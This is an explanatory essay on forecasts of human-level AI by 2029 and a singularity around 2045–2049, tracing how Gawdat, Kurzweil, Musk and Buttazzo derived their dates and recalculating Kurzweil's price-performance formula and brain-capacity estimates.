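# The forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and of a singularity by 2049, and how the dates were derived

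## What do the forecasts say will happen in 2029 and 2049?

In his 2021 book *Scary Smart*, Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google's innovation arm, Google X, predicts that machines will be smarter than humans by 2029 and that AI will be a billion times smarter than the smartest human by 2049. He calls the second event the singularity. Definitions of the term vary, but it generally means a point at which machine intelligence makes technological change too fast or too deep to predict. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had been giving 2029 as his year for human-level AI since 1999, and Elon Musk has since made a far larger claim about the same year.

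### The two claims in *Scary Smart*

In the introduction to the German edition of *Scary Smart* (2022), Gawdat gives both dates but names no forecaster for either. He reports forecasts that machine intelligence will progress from specific tasks to general intelligence by 2029, and adds without qualification that there will be machines smarter than humans by then. He expects them to know more than people, because they can use the whole internet as memory, and to pool what they learn. When a driver has an accident, only that driver learns from it, but he says that when a self-driving car makes a mistake, every other self-driving car learns from it, including those not yet built. By 2049, he says, machines will surpass humans by a factor of a billion in everything, and he compares a person beside such a machine to a housefly beside Einstein.

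Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Scary Smart* (2021) makes the looser claim that AI will be "a billion times more intelligent than humans", without mentioning the smartest human. The factor has no unit, so it's hard to say how much the difference matters. Gawdat came close to conceding this in an interview with Thought Economics. "We don't really know what intelligence is," he said, and he described it by its effects, such as grasping complex concepts, solving problems and planning. None of these has a scale on which one mind could score a billion times as high as another. Later in the interview he put human intelligence at 1% of the machines', a hundredfold gap. He was talking loosely, but the two figures differ by a factor of ten million. Unless someone ties the billion to a measurable quantity, such as computing speed, it is safest to read it as "beyond comparison".

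### Kurzweil's pair and Musk's post

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil recalls predicting in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that an AI would pass the Turing test by 2029, and repeating the prediction in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil thinks an AI will need more than human-level ability to pass, and that by the time it can, it will be far ahead of the best humans in most fields. He thinks it would also have to hide its strengths, because a judge could recognize a program that solved any mathematical problem instantly.

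He has also predicted other events for 2029. MIT Libraries (2011), summarising the 2005 book, give 2029 as his date for reverse engineering the human brain. In March 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that by 2029 AI "will match any person".

Kurzweil predicts that the singularity, which he defines as a merger of people with AI, will happen in 2045. He expects nanotechnology to begin connecting the brain to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud in the 2030s, and to have extended human minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. In his answers to readers' questions about *The Singularity Is Near*, he instead predicts that the machine intelligence people create in 2045 will be one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

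Gawdat also uses the figure of a billion, but he compares the machines with one person, while Kurzweil compares them with everybody. If intelligence adds up across people, which is a big assumption, Kurzweil's machines of 2045 are billions of times more powerful than Gawdat's of 2049, and they arrive four years sooner. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, finds it unclear why any particular event should occur when hardware reaches that level. It also asks why the changes Kurzweil expects in the early 2030s would not already count as a profound and disruptive transformation. These objections are fair, and Kurzweil's 2045 is easier to read as a point on a hardware growth curve than as the date of a particular event.

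Musk, who runs Tesla and the AI company xAI, made his forecast in a post on X on 13 March 2024, the date given in Modern Ghana's *AI will be smarter than all humans combined by 2029*. He was responding to Kurzweil's appearance on Rogan's podcast, as FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. He wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and that "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined."

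Musk gave no reasons in the post. A month later, in an interview that Morris (2024) covered in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, he repeated his forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human, now "probably around the end of next year". He also said that microchip bottlenecks were easing. Morris adds that Musk had earlier given 2029 as the date for a smaller milestone, "full" artificial general intelligence, and that his forecasts are often premature. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Musk had moved the date for AI to surpass all humans combined to 2030, and his wording had changed from "probably" to "confident".

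| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Date of statement | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gawdat | 2029 | Machines are smarter than humans | 2021 | Forecasts by people he does not name |
| Gawdat | 2049 | AI is a billion times smarter, in everything, than the smartest human | 2021 | None given alongside the claim |
| Kurzweil | 2029 | An AI passes a valid Turing test | 1999; repeated 2005 and 2024 | Exponential growth in computing |
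| Kurzweil | 2045 | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times | 2005; repeated 2024 | Long-term exponential trends in computing and other technologies |
| Musk, as reported by FOX 35 Orlando | 2029 | AI is probably smarter than all humans combined | March 2024 | None in the post |

If an AI fooled careful judges in a long text conversation in 2029, it would confirm Kurzweil's Turing-test forecast. Gawdat's forecast would still be disputed, and Musk's would gain very little support. The three men forecast different things for 2029, so headlines that present them as agreeing are right only about the year.

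### Human-level AI and superintelligence

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Swinburne's *Will AI ever reach human-level intelligence?* (2023) defines it more strictly as the point at which AI can tackle any intellectual task a human can. Neither definition specifies which humans the AI must match. A system might match an average adult at everything but do worse than specialists in their own fields, or it might outperform most specialists but fail at something a child finds easy. Gawdat's "smarter than humans" could mean any of these.

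The Turing test is meant to avoid the problem by looking only at behaviour. Good (1962) explained in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that Alan Turing had no interest in metaphysics here and took thinking to be the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter as a human would. But as Kurzweil points out, Turing did not specify how to run the test. A short chat with an inattentive judge is much easier to pass than an afternoon with a suspicious one. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and the two men wrote their own, much harder rules for it.

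Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

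The distinction between speed and quality of thought matters for any claim that machines will be some number of times smarter than humans. By Kurzweil's figures, neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and digital circuits at several billion, a ratio of roughly ten million. A machine with that full speed advantage could still think no better than a dog.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

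Kurzweil says that the price-performance of computing, meaning the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, now doubles about every sixteen months. This growth is exponential, which means that the amount multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. At that pace, a thousand dollars would buy eight times as much computing after four years (three doublings) and about 33,000 times as much after twenty years (fifteen doublings).

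That gain is enormous but far short of a billionfold. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings, or forty years at sixteen months each. To fit between 2029 and 2049, the doublings would have to come every eight months. This calculation doesn't refute Gawdat, because developers can also improve AI by spending more money and writing better software. But much of his billionfold increase would have to come from sources other than the falling price of computing.

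Musk's post is more extreme, but it is difficult to say what would count as AI passing all humans combined, because nobody knows how clever about eight billion people are together. If their combined intelligence were a plain sum, and AI passed any single human at the end of 2025 and all humans combined at the end of 2029, AI's intelligence would have to double about 33 times in four years, or about once every six weeks. Musk probably did not mean a sum, since eight billion people together are not eight billion times as clever as one person.

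### What a median forecast is

Gawdat and Kurzweil each give a single year for each event, without a probability. Researchers who survey experts usually report the median instead, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted from earliest to latest. If five experts say 2028, 2031, 2040, 2060 and "never", the median is 2040. An average wouldn't work here because it can't include "never".

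One person's forecast can also have a median, which is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Somebody with a median of 2040 might still see a one-in-five chance that it will happen by 2029. So if a survey's median is decades later than Kurzweil's date, most of the experts think the event probably won't happen by his date, but they don't necessarily rule it out.

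### Three meanings of "singularity"

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit to prediction. He argued that once technology creates minds greater than ours, "our models must be discarded", because those minds will be driving events. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He considered the creation of superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only a glut of technical advances.

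In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) had earlier imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. The result would be an "intelligence explosion," which many writers now also call the singularity. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* develops the idea in more detail. It distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs AI to improve chip production as well.

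Kurzweil also expects machine intelligence to redesign itself in ever faster cycles, and he puts the singularity at the point where "unenhanced human intelligence" can no longer follow. He thinks people who have joined their minds to the machines will be able to keep up, so the wall that Vinge saw across the future would block only those who stay unenhanced. He also warns against taking "singularity" literally, because it is a metaphor from mathematics and physics and he does not expect the rate of change to become infinite.

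Gawdat dismisses the idea that people will merge with machines. In the Thought Economics interview he called it "wishful thinking" that machines so much smarter than people would want to stay connected to them. Like Vinge, he defines the singularity as the moment beyond which nobody can forecast, but he dates it differently. For Vinge that moment comes with the first minds greater than human, which exist by 2029 in Gawdat's own chronology, so Gawdat's singularity comes twenty years later than Vinge's would.

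In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. Two are Vinge's and Good's. The third, in which he placed Kurzweil, holds that technology follows smooth curves that let people date future inventions fairly precisely. Yudkowsky thought the schools' basic ideas support one another, but their strong versions conflict. They disagree, for example, about extending Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors that has made computers more powerful, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The extension is worthless on Vinge's view, because it requires guessing what a superior mind will do, and too slow on Good's, because the machines will be improving themselves at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Gawdat's 2049 figure is open to both objections, since he expects smarter-than-human machines by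 2029 and then predicts how far they will have advanced two decades later.

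## How did Ray Kurzweil arrive at 2029?

Kurzweil extrapolated the price of computing to estimate when $1,000 would buy as many calculations per second as a human brain performs, which gave a date of about 2023. He then used his judgement to add some years for researchers to work out the software. He kept the 2029 forecast when his hardware date changed.

### The date in his books

Kurzweil started with a much wider range of dates. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test between 2020 and 2070, so well that no reasonable person who knew the field would question the result. The year 2029 falls in the first fifth of that range.

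The single year comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which has a chapter of predictions for each of 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil expected many reports of computers passing the Turing test by 2019, though not under rigorous conditions, and expected machines to pass it routinely by 2029. He probably chose 2029 partly because of the book's layout, since the four years are ten, twenty, thirty and a hundred years after it was published. If he had expected the first solid pass in 2025, he would have (had to) put it in the 2029 chapter too.

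Kurzweil has given both 1989 and 1999 as the year he first made the 2029 forecast. The texts support 1999. The 1990 book is the best evidence of what he thought in 1989, and it gives a fifty-year range instead of a single year. In his 2024 book, he also dates the forecast to 1999.

By 2024 Kurzweil was also citing AI's progress to support the date. He had thought that passing the Turing test by 2029 would require AI to master a wide variety of intellectual tasks by 2020, and he counts Go, *Jeopardy!*, radiology and drug discovery as evidence that it did. He adds that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting website Metaculus matched his date exactly. He had already derived the date in his earlier work, and these are his reasons for keeping it.

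### The law of accelerating returns

The hardware date is based on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presents it as a law of evolution that covers both biology and technology. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, and he thinks this makes the rate of exponential growth grow exponentially. Any particular method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new one to replace it each time and continue the overall exponential trend.

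Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines use five technologies: the electromechanical devices of the 1890 US census, the relay machines of wartime codebreaking, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019, and he thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would then keep increasing speed per dollar.

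A quantity that doubles at regular intervals makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Kurzweil found that his line for computer speed per dollar bent upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing in 2001.

The usual objection is that exponential growth runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and multiply until they have eaten the food. Kurzweil replies that technology depends on better tools and human ingenuity, neither of which is close to running out, and that when one method levels off, another has always replaced it. He counts at least four such replacements in computing, which is a small number of cases to support a law, and all of them come from one industry. *The Singularity Is Near* has similar charts for many other technologies, but *Review of Kurzweil,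 'The Singularity is Near'* raises the suspicion that he cherry-picked them, since he doesn't mention the many technologies that have violated the law.

This criticism weakens the general law more than the 2029 forecast, which requires only that computing keep getting cheaper at a good pace for another couple of decades. Kurzweil's 2024 version of the law is also narrower. In this version, information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He now describes his chart of price-performance from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line, although the notable feature of the chart in 2001 was that the line wasn't straight.

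### The formula

Kurzweil fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. It appears in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, where S is the number of calculations per second (cps) that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

The 2001 essay gives the same formula but with "A13" in place of the year, apparently a cell reference left over from his spreadsheet.

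The fraction 20.40/6.00 in the formula equals 3.4. For 1900, 3.4 is raised to the power of zero, which makes 1, so the power of ten is 6 − 11 = −5. A thousand dollars then bought a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second, or about one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000, 3.4 is raised to the power of one, so the power of ten is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second.

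For 2023, 3.4 to the power of 1.23 is about 4.505. Multiplying by 6 gives 27.03, and subtracting 11 leaves 16.03, so $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which is Kurzweil's 2005 estimate for one human brain. For 2029, the same steps give an exponent of 18.09, so $1,000 buys the capacity of somewhat more than a hundred brains. The table shows how the doubling time shrinks over the years, with all values calculated from the formula.

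| Year | cps for $1,000 | Doubling time in that year | Human brains, at 10¹⁶ cps each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years | Practically none |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years | Practically none |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months | One four-millionth |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months | 1 |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 months | About 120 |

The formula therefore gives no particular reason to choose 2029. The curve passes the equivalent of a hundred brains around then, but Kurzweil never argues that an AI needs that much hardware to pass the Turing test.

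The continuing acceleration changes this forecast by only a few years. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 14 months, $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing in 2026 instead of 2023. With the 16-month doubling time that Kurzweil reports in his 2024 book, and the same starting point, the year would be 2029. His forecast could then still hold, but only if the software were ready as soon as the hardware was.

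### Why the exponent itself grows

In an ordinary exponential, the power of ten rises by the same amount every year. In Kurzweil's formula the yearly rise gets bigger, and he derives this shape from a small model. Let V be the computing speed that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to speed because engineers use computers to design computers:

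V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.

Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that people put into computing, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N times V, because a thousand computers help engineers more than one does. The equation becomes:

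dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) × W

The multiplier in front of W, previously a constant, now rises every year. The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)), an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil mistakenly prints a solution whose exponent simplifies to one that grows with the square of time, which is slower, though he calls it a double exponential. He corrected the algebra in 2005 and kept the same fitted formula.

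In the appendix he also derives double exponential growth from the value of networks. He estimates that a network with n members is worth about n × log(n), because each member benefits a little whenever the network grows. If existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge in the same way, the growth rate of knowledge rises as it accumulates.

The model makes the curve's shape plausible, but it doesn't supply the numbers in the formula, and those numbers are hard to reconcile with the model if we take it literally. The fitted curve requires c₄, the growth rate of spending on computing, to be only about 1.2% a year, or a factor of 3.4 per century. Kurzweil puts spending in 2005 at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.2% annual growth, spending would have been nearly $300 billion in 1905, when computing consisted of mechanical calculators and census tabulators. Real spending must have grown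 far faster, and under his model that should have made the curve bend far more sharply. The formula is therefore best treated as a curve fitted to old data, and the model as a possible explanation of why it might keep bending.

### How much computing is a brain?

In 2001, Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by an average of 1,000 connections per neuron and an assumed 200 calculations per second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), or 20 million billion. He counts calculations at the connections because he thinks most of the brain's information processing happens there.

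In 2005 Kurzweil used a figure of 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps), which he considered enough to reproduce what each of the brain's regions does without copying every detail of how it does it. He thought that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps, a thousand times more.

The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 profile of Kurzweil, understates his estimate of the brain's processing power by a factor of a million, giving it as about 20 billion calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 bought that lower speed in 2003.

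Other people got lower numbers by starting from the retina. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the retina's edge and motion detectors with computer vision programs that do similar work, and concluded that the retina's processing is equivalent to about 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain is 100,000 times larger, which gives about 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. *Brain limits* also scales up from the retina, and gets a range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second because estimates of the number of nerve cells in the brain vary by a factor of a hundred.

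An instruction, an operation and one of Kurzweil's calculations are not quite the same thing. If we ignore that, his formula can turn each estimate into a year:

| Estimate of the brain's capacity | Source | Year in which $1,000 buys it on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² per second | *Brain limits*, low end | 2010 |
| 10¹⁴ per second | Moravec | 2017 |
| 10¹⁶ per second | Kurzweil, 2005 | 2023 |
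| 2 × 10¹⁶ per second | Kurzweil, 2001 | 2024 |
| 10¹⁹ per second | Kurzweil, 2005, with every connection in detail | 2032 |

Kurzweil says that even an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his prediction by only a relatively small number of years. That is true of an error of a doubling or two, but across the full range of estimates the date moves by 22 years, and the highest estimate puts the hardware after 2029. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected the necessary hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. He reached the same decade as Kurzweil with an estimate of the brain's computing power that was a hundred times lower, so he must have been extrapolating a slower trend, and the two differences happen to cancel out.

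The 2001 essay also assumes a discount on computing. Kurzweil says that his figures for 2000 and later count the simple calculations needed to imitate neural connections, which are at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones, especially on specialized, partly analog hardware. He says the discount is worth about six years. If AI has to run on conventional calculations at the conventional price, the curve reaches the computing power of one brain for $1,000 at the end of 2028, so the discount accounts for nearly the whole gap between his hardware date and 2029.

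A company or government that wanted to build the first human-level AI could spend a million dollars on hardware instead of waiting for a $1,000 machine. On Kurzweil's curve, a million dollars bought one brain's worth of computing in 2013, and in the 2001 essay he expected supercomputers to reach that level by 2010. The $1,000 price makes more sense as a forecast of when ordinary people will own such hardware than as the starting point for a forecast of when the first AI will pass a test. Starting from the supercomputer date leaves about nineteen years to develop the software, instead of six.

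### The years for software

In both the 2001 essay and the 2005 book, Kurzweil calls the computing capacity "necessary but not sufficient". Machines would also need software to think, and he believed the best way to get it was to copy the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in ever finer detail, build working models of its regions, and apply the principles they discovered to machines.

AI Impacts reconstructed why he thought this would be finished in time. In 2005 he argued that the resolution of brain-scanning tools was doubling every year, that databases of scans and models were doubling in size about once a year, and that working models followed soon after the data. He concluded that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially too. He liked to compare this with the Human Genome Project. Critics had calculated from the speed of the early machines that the project would take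 thousands of years, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil never measures the progress of software in years or compares it with the progress of hardware. The objection seems right, and this gap is the weakest point in the derivation. To date an event by extrapolating an exponential, you need to know how fast the quantity grows and how much of it is enough. Kurzweil has both for hardware, where his target is an uncertain 10¹⁶ cps, but he has only growth rates for software. Researchers could work out what fraction of the genome they had read because they knew its length, but nobody knows what fraction of the brain's principles neuroscientists have found. A database can double in size every year without anyone getting closer to explaining how people understand a sentence.

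His own dates for brain scanning also leave little time before 2029. In the 1999 profile he expected scanners to have the resolution and speed to scan an entire brain by 2020 to 2025, and to record every relevant detail of somebody's brain by 2029. In the 2001 essay he says the most practical way to capture all that detail is to send billions of tiny robots through the brain's blood vessels, a technology he expected by 2030. If AI had to wait for complete scans, 2029 would be too early. Kurzweil would probably answer that complete scans are for copying a particular person, and that engineers can learn the brain's general principles from much less. In that case, the pace of scanning isn't a very good guide to when they will learn them.

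Kurzweil also kept the 2029 date when his hardware forecasts changed. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by around 2020, which left nine years for software. By 2005 he expected the match in about 2023, which left six. He had also predicted in 1999 that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of a thousand brains in 2029, while his later formula gives about 120 using his 2005 estimate of the brain's computing power and only about 60 using his 2001 estimate. If he had calculated 2029 from the hardware, these revisions should have pushed it back by a few years. The simpler explanation is that he had already settled on 2029 and saw nothing in the new figures to change his mind, though he could have had good reasons to become more optimistic about software by exactly the same amount.

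In 2001, Kurzweil also suggested a route to the software other than brain scanning. Developers could train large neural networks to read and then have them read all the world's literature. This method is much closer than brain scanning to how developers build today's language models. He expected computers to be reading and understanding on their own by the second decade of the century.

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil explains why neural networks with many layers took so long to work. In 1964 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt told him that such networks should overcome the failings of his own single-layer machine. Rosenblatt hadn't tried it, and for decades they needed more computing power and training data than anyone had. They became practical as the price-performance of computing improved by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016. This history supports Kurzweil's belief that AI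 advances at the pace of its hardware, but not his expectation that the software would come from detailed models of the brain, because developers got most of the way to fluent conversation without them. If a machine passes a strict Turing test by 2029, he'll have been right about the date but mostly wrong about where the software would come from.

### Buttazzo's route through computer memory

Giorgio Buttazzo, a computer scientist at the University of Pavia, also arrived at 2029 in *Artificial Consciousness* (2001), by extrapolating computer memory instead of speed. He was estimating when a computer could become self-aware, not when it could pass for human in conversation. He assumed that an artificial neural network would have to be at least as complex as the human brain to become self-aware, because simpler brains do not seem to produce conscious thought.

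Buttazzo assumed that the brain has 10¹² neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁵ connections in total. A computer can store the strength of one connection in 4 bytes, so storing them all takes 4 million gigabytes. He added another million gigabytes for the neurons' outputs and other internal states, bringing the total to 5 million gigabytes, or 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

The memory of a typical personal computer had grown tenfold every four years since 1980, which he expressed as:

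year = 1966 + 4 × log₁₀(bytes)

The logarithm of a million bytes is 6, so the formula gives 1990, when personal computers did typically have about one megabyte. The logarithm of 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes is about 15.7. Four times that is 62.8, and adding 1966 gives 2028.8, which rounds to 2029.

Buttazzo's forecast is hardly independent confirmation of Kurzweil's. Memory that grows tenfold every four years doubles about every 14 months, which is also the doubling time on Kurzweil's curve in 2000. Both men were extrapolating the same boom in cheap chips, and both set their targets by counting the brain's connections. Buttazzo also knew Kurzweil's work and cites him as having made a similar prediction.

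Buttazzo's 2029 is a date for hardware alone, which he calls a necessary but not sufficient condition. He declines to estimate how long the theory of neural networks and of the mind will take to catch up. Kurzweil's 2029 includes six years for software after the hardware arrives in 2023, so Buttazzo's date should be compared with Kurzweil's 2023. Adding the same six years would have given Buttazzo 2035. His result also depends on a neuron count ten times as high as Kurzweil's, and with Kurzweil's 100 billion neurons his formula gives 2025.

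Buttazzo (2023) returned to the subject in *Rise of artificial general intelligence*. He recalled 2029 as a possible date for the conditions that conscious machines would need, and asked whether it was still realistic. He then asked whether the singularity, which he described as the event in which machines reach human intellectual abilities, was getting closer. His formula had estimated only when a computer would have enough memory to store 10¹⁵ connection strengths, which falls far short of matching those abilities.

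## Where does 2049 come from?

Kurzweil's 2005 book gives 2049 as the year when $1,000 will buy as much computing capacity as all human brains combined. He puts the singularity in 2045, a date he gets from a separate calculation. Gawdat credits Kurzweil with the method and the figure of a billion, but he calls 2049 his own prediction and has since given earlier dates.

### The computing capacity of the human race

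Kurzweil's calculation is in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. He multiplies his estimate of 10¹⁶ calculations per second (cps) for one brain by ten billion people to get 10²⁶ cps for the human race. He then uses his price-performance formula to date three milestones: $1,000 buys one brain's capacity around 2023, one cent buys it around 2037, and $1,000 buys the capacity of the human race "around the year 2049".

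For 2049, the formula raises 3.4 to the power of 1.49, which gives about 6.193. Six times that is 37.16, and subtracting 11 leaves 26.16, so $1,000 buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ cps. The curve passes 10²⁶ in the second half of 2048, so "around 2049" is a close approximation.

By then the curve is so steep that the estimate of human capacity has little effect on the date. Ten billion people is a generous count, but using eight billion makes the date less than three months earlier. Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's speed, which was twice as high, still gives 2049. Moravec's estimate, which was a hundred times lower, gives 2044, and Kurzweil's figure for simulating every connection in detail gives 2055.

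The growth rate matters much more. In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time shrinks from 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2049. If it had stayed at 14 months, $1,000 would not buy the capacity of the human race until the mid-2060s, or until the 2070s with the 16-month doubling time in his 2024 book. The same changes delay his date for a single brain by only three to six years. The 2049 date therefore depends heavily on the assumption that exponential growth itself keeps speeding up.

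Kurzweil's 2049 milestone is a forecast that a computer with 10²⁶ cps will cost $1,000. He doesn't tie it to any event or say that such a computer would do anything in particular.

### Why Kurzweil says 2045

AI Impacts reconstructed the argument for 2045 from the main text of *The Singularity Is Near*. Here Kurzweil looks at how much computing capacity the world adds each year. He says that people spend more than $100 billion a year on computing, and he expects this to reach $1 trillion by 2030. (In the appendix he says that it is already about $1 trillion.)

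Kurzweil expects $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s. A year's spending of $1 trillion, which is a billion times as much, would then add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ cps, equal to the capacity of the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy that same 10²⁶ cps. A year's spending would still be a billion times larger, so it would add 10³⁵ cps, a billion times humanity's capacity. He dates the singularity to that point.

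Kurzweil also applies the claim to individuals. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. This version agrees with the one about humanity's total capacity if everyone gets an equal share of the new capacity, since multiplying the total by a billion would then multiply each person's share by a billion. But the two would agree only about hardware, and Kurzweil would still have to show that a person with a billion times the computing capacity has a billion times the intelligence.

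The main text and the appendix are inconsistent, though. For 2045, the formula gives only 10^24.4 cps for $1,000, about a fortieth of what the argument requires. If Kurzweil had used his formula and kept annual spending on computing at $1 trillion, he would have dated the singularity to 2049. A 2045 date would require the world to spend about $41 trillion a year. With $10 trillion a year the date would be 2046, so he could perhaps defend 2045 as a round number if he expected spending to keep rising.

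In the early 2030s the mismatch is reversed, because the formula reaches 10¹⁷ cps for $1,000 by the end of 2025. Getting from 10¹⁷ in 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would require price-performance to double every five months, which is faster than anything on Kurzweil's curve. AI Impacts reports that he also allows for up to 10²⁹ cps of new capacity a year in the early 2030s. From that level, each doubling would take about eight months, which is still faster than the formula gives for those years. He seems to have chosen round numbers for the main text without checking them against the appendix.

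AI Impacts' most serious objection to the argument is that the threshold of a billion is arbitrary. It says the number might make some sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should have happened, but that isn't a reason to expect the disruption at that level. The date depends heavily on the threshold. The table uses Kurzweil's formula and assumes spending of $1 trillion a year.

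| New capacity each year, compared with the human race | What $1,000 must buy | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10¹⁷ cps | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 10²⁰ cps | 2034 |
| A million times | 10²³ cps | 2042 |
| A billion times | 10²⁶ cps | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 10²⁹ cps | 2055 |

Kurzweil rejects the point at which machines equal humanity as the threshold for the singularity because he thinks it would not yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why a thousandfold or a millionfold expansion would also fall short.

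AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares the computing capacity produced in a year with the total capacity of human brains. He should also have counted the machines from earlier years that are still running. The mistake is minor, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Near 2049 on Kurzweil's curve, a dollar buys almost three times as much computing each year as it did the year before, so all the older machines together would add only about half as much capacity as the new ones. Counting them would make the date about five months earlier.

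Finally, Kurzweil argues that machine intelligence will be better than ours because machines are more accurate and can always run at peak capacity. AI Impacts replies that having some advantages over people doesn't give machines an advantage overall. The calculation depends on a machine's cps being worth at least as much as a brain's. If people don't know how to use the hardware as well as a brain uses its neurons, 10²⁶ cps could achieve much less than the human race does.

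### Where Gawdat got his figures

Gawdat names no source for 2049 in the introduction to *Scary Smart*. In a 2022 webcast for the property finance company Walker & Dunlop, he said that "we use" Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns to calculate the rise of machine intelligence. He said Kurzweil had predicted that machines would be a billion times smarter than us by 2045, while he himself predicted 2049. He didn't explain the four-year difference but called it "not a big deal", because machines would have outsmarted people long before then.

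He had also told his host that the consensus date for smarter-than-human machines was 2029. For the later date, he cited "the consensus, or at least Ray Kurzweil".

There is more evidence that Gawdat drew on Kurzweil. Shortform's *1-Page PDF Summary of Scary Smart* notes that Gawdat cites Kurzweil. In *Superintelligence*, a 2022 response to an article in the newspaper La Presse, Yoshua Bengio repeats a line that the newspaper attributes to Gawdat, that the next century will bring 20,000 years of AI progress at the current rate instead of 100. Kurzweil wrote almost exactly the same sentence about technological progress in general in his 2001 essay.

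Kurzweil got the figure of about 20,000 years by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade and that the acceleration itself speeds up. Doubling every decade would alone produce nearly 15,000 years of progress in a century, measured at the starting rate. He counted from 2001, so "today's rate" meant the rate at the turn of the century. About twenty years later, Gawdat applied the same total to AI alone.

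Documents show that Gawdat used Kurzweil's method and believed the billion was Kurzweil's forecast, but the link between his 2049 and the year in Kurzweil's appendix is only an inference. It's tempting because a $1,000 computer with the capacity of ten billion brains has ten billion times the capacity of one person's brain. The appendix also predicts that machines will be "billions of times more powerful" than biological minds before mid-century. With "intelligent" in place of "powerful", that is very close to "a billion times more intelligent", a phrase the engineering institution IET quotes in its review of *Scary Smart*.

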